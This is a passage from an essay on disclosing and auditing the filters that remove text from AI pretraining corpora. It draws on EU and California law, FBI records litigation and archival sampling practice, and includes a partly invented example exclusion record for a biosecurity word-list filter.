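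Companies say little about their training data partly because disclosure carries legal risk. "The Pile" lists the components of the corpus of the same name, including Books3, a collection of pirated books. A copyright complaint followed, and the corpus was taken offline, though people still use it. Describing exclusions is less risky than describing contents, but it still carries some risk, because a company that lists the pages it removed admits that it copied them.

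### What the law requires

Two laws now oblige developers to describe their training data, and both are mainly concerned with what went in.

The European Union's AI Act requires anyone who offers a general-purpose model there to publish a summary of its training content. The European Commission's template for this summary, issued in July 2025, requires developers to name their large public datasets and the most heavily used web domains. In the one part that covers exclusion, developers describe in general terms how they avoided or removed content that is illegal under EU law, for example with block lists or classifiers. Much racist abuse and microbiology papers are legal, so a developer can complete this part without mentioning the filters discussed here. The template does not require figures for how much text a filter removed.

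Another part of the Act goes further, requiring developers to keep technical documentation that covers how they filtered their data and to give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. The public does not see it, and developers of many open-source models are exempt from keeping it. This exemption is unfortunate, because filtering matters most for models that anyone can download.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers who breach these duties up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models that were on the market before August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

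California's training-data transparency law, AB 2013, took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their datasets, including whether they cleaned or modified the data and why. One sentence about removing unsafe content would probably satisfy that requirement. The law sets no penalty of its own, so anyone enforcing it would probably have to rely on the state's general rules against unfair business practices.

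Neither law gives outsiders what the plaintiffs had in the immigration case: a published description of the material to be removed, a chance to object before it was removed, and a right to an answer. The AI Office could get closer to this without a new statute by asking for error rates along with descriptions of filters.

### Inspecting text that should stay secret

Developers have little reason to hide the toxic text they remove, since most of it is still on the web. But a list of the dangerous technical pages that a good weapons filter had removed would save an attacker the work of finding them. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that finding good material is the attacker's main obstacle, so publishing such a list could undo part of what the filter achieved.

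But secrecy also hides a bad filter's mistakes. If only the developer can see the removed pages, nobody else can tell whether they contain methods for making weapons or guidelines for treating pneumonia.

The same conflict arose over the FBI's files. Judge Greene wanted archivists to inspect even tax returns, grand jury evidence and electronic surveillance material, but Wald and colleagues ruled that he had no authority to order this. In the case files they did read, the archivists accepted that the FBI would mask some sensitive passages, and their sheets had a place to note what it had masked.

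Auditors of a filter could work on similar terms. The auditor draws the sample, the developer fetches the documents, and vetted specialists read them on the developer's own computers. The developer may mask a passage, but the auditor publishes how many documents had masked passages. If a third did, readers will know not to put much trust in the result. The auditor must be the one who draws the sample. Archivists learned much less than they might have from the 76 files they saw in 1978, because the FBI had picked them.

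Much of what outsiders want to know needs no protection. The percentage of documents removed, the error rate and the name of the person who approved the filter wouldn't help anyone build a weapon. The list of search terms is a harder case. O'Brien and colleagues drew theirs from a collection of papers that researchers can get only by application, and a developer could release its own list on the same terms. A company that wants to protect trade secrets can ask auditors to sign a confidentiality agreement, as long as the agreement doesn't cover their findings.

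### An exclusion record for one filter

Suppose a developer reuses the stricter, word-list-only filter from *Deep Ignorance* to build a new open-weight model from the same corpus. In the record below, the facts about the filter are real, but the audit, the objection, the approver and the dates are invented.

| Heading | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To keep the model from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. We did not design the filter to remove abuse or misinformation. |
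| Criterion | The document contains terms from a list of about 6,000, which a language model extracted from 24,453 papers on sensitive biology. Vetted auditors may read the list. |
| Threshold | Two listed terms. No classifier or person checks the document afterward. |
| Amount removed | 8.42 percent of documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.36 percent in the final stage. |
| Who is affected | Hospital laboratories, vaccine researchers, public-health staff and their patients, who may get worse answers about infections. |
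| Known errors | In the final stage, a classifier would have kept almost half of the removed documents. Specialists read 300 removed documents and would have kept 138 (46 percent, give or take 5.6 points). We have not yet estimated how many dangerous documents the filter missed. |
| Objections and answers | A hospital network asked us to add the classifier as a second check. We declined for this release, because we cannot recall the model once people have downloaded it. Vetted laboratories can use an unfiltered version. |
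| Approver | The head of biosecurity, who did not build the filter. |
| Review date | December 1, 2027, or earlier if anyone wants to use the filter on another corpus. |

The entry on errors would be awkward for the developer because critics could cite an exact figure for how much harmless biology was removed. Removing that much may still be right for a model that anyone can download, but the developer would have to defend the choice in public. The row for objections follows from the immigration ruling. The approver comes from outside the team because Judge Greene distrusted a system in which the people who made the records also decided which ones mattered.

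### How many documents an auditor has to read

According to MARAC, an association of archivists in the mid-Atlantic states, archivists turned to sampling partly because critics found their decisions about large, mixed groups of records too subjective. Sampling stops anyone from choosing only convenient documents and lets the auditor state how wrong the result might be, although the judgment of each document remains subjective.

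Suppose an auditor draws 300 removed documents at random and finds that none of them is a false removal. If 1 percent of all the removals were false, the chance of drawing 300 in a row without finding one would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049,

or just under 5 percent. The auditor can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the false-removal rate is below about 1 percent. If the filter removed a million documents, as many as 10,000 of those removals could still be mistakes.

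For the panels' example of 30 false removals in 300, the margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9 / 300) ≈ 0.034,

so the true rate probably lies between 6.6 and 13.4 percent. This margin covers only the luck of the draw. It does not allow for readers who misjudge documents or disagree about what counts as harmful.

A developer also needs a rule for when to reject a filter. The FBI archivists had a table for this, prepared by the statistician Edward Bryant. It limited to 5 percent the risk of destroying a class in which more than a chosen share of files had historical value. If that share was 10 percent and the archivists had read 35 files, they could destroy the class only if none of the 35 was valuable. The explanation beside the table mistakenly allows destruction when one of the 35 is valuable. If 10 percent of the files in a class were valuable, a sample of 35 would contain no more than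 one of them about 12 percent of the time, which is above the 5 percent limit.

The same method works for a filter. If panels have set a limit of 5 percent false removals, an auditor who reads 300 documents should approve the filter only if eight or fewer are false removals. A filter with a true rate of exactly 5 percent would produce 15 on average and would pass by chance about three times in 100. But a filter with a true rate of 3 percent, which is within the limit, would fail slightly more often than it passed, so its developer would benefit from paying for a larger sample.

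The archivists' practice of taking extra files from small classes is just as useful. If 2,000 of a million removed documents came from a forum for patients with a rare disease, a random sample of 300 would probably include one of them or none. The auditor can separately draw 35 documents from that forum. If none of them is a false removal, the forum's false-removal rate is probably below about 8 percent, which is imprecise but much better than having no estimate.

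None of this reveals what the filter missed, because the missed documents are among those the developer kept. If two in every 1,000 kept documents are harmful, a random sample of 300 will contain no harmful documents about 55 percent of the time. When the filter uses a classifier, auditors can instead look at documents that scored just under the threshold, where misses are more likely, and report those results separately.

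### Reappraising inherited filters

Leonard Rapport, who worked at the National Archives from 1949 to 1984, argued in 1981 that old records should have no "grandfather clause." He thought archivists should ask from time to time whether they would accept a collection if someone offered it today, and get rid of it if they would not. In a later article, Rapport wrote that appraisers owe taxpayers a justification for storing records forever, and concluded that the best appraisal is the one that does the least harm.

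Karen Benedict, another American archivist, replied in 1984 that archivists should reappraise collections only in emergencies, not as a routine way of managing them. An archivist who discards records people aren't currently using may destroy what the next generation wants. The Society of American Archivists later moved closer to Rapport's position. Its guidelines, first issued in 2012, treat reappraisal as a normal part of the job, provided that archivists follow a consistent procedure, honor their agreements with donors and record what they removed and why.

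Benedict's objection is strong because archivists who reappraise a collection can discard what their predecessors kept but can't recover what their predecessors destroyed. A corpus builder who reappraises a filter can usually restore the excluded text, so the case for regular review is much stronger than in an archive. Benedict's worry about fashion still applies, since each new team could change the filter to suit current controversies. If each team records and dates its reasons, the next team can at least see what changed.

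In the FBI case, government lawyers also argued that the schedules of 1975 and 1976 merely reaffirmed the approval of 1946 and so needed no fresh scrutiny. Wald and colleagues refused to accept a one-paragraph description from almost forty years earlier as permission under laws that Congress had since rewritten. They noted that members of the congressional committee that used to approve such requests had admitted that for years they had no idea what they were approving.

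Developers casually reuse existing filters. C4 was filtered with a word list meant for a search box, and others then copied C4. OpenAI reused GPT-4o's filters for gpt-oss. That may have been sensible, but GPT-4o ran on the company's own servers, while anyone can download gpt-oss and retrain it, so a filter strict enough for GPT-4o may be too weak for gpt-oss.

Before reusing a filter, a developer should find out what its makers wanted it to do and check whether the new model has the same purpose. The developer should then run it on the new corpus and read 300 of the documents it removes, because error rates from another corpus may not apply. If nobody can find out why a term is on the filter's list, someone should have to justify keeping it.

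A developer can review its exclusions only if it has kept what it needs to check them, and anyone who relied on Perspective will lose that ability when it closes. A developer should store the classifier, along with the score and web address of every removed document. It is safer to keep the text as well, because the pages may disappear from the web. If the text is dangerous, all of this should be kept in restricted storage.

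By 1982, federal regulations required agencies to review their retention schedules every year. The best time for a corpus builder to review its exclusions is just before the next pretraining run.
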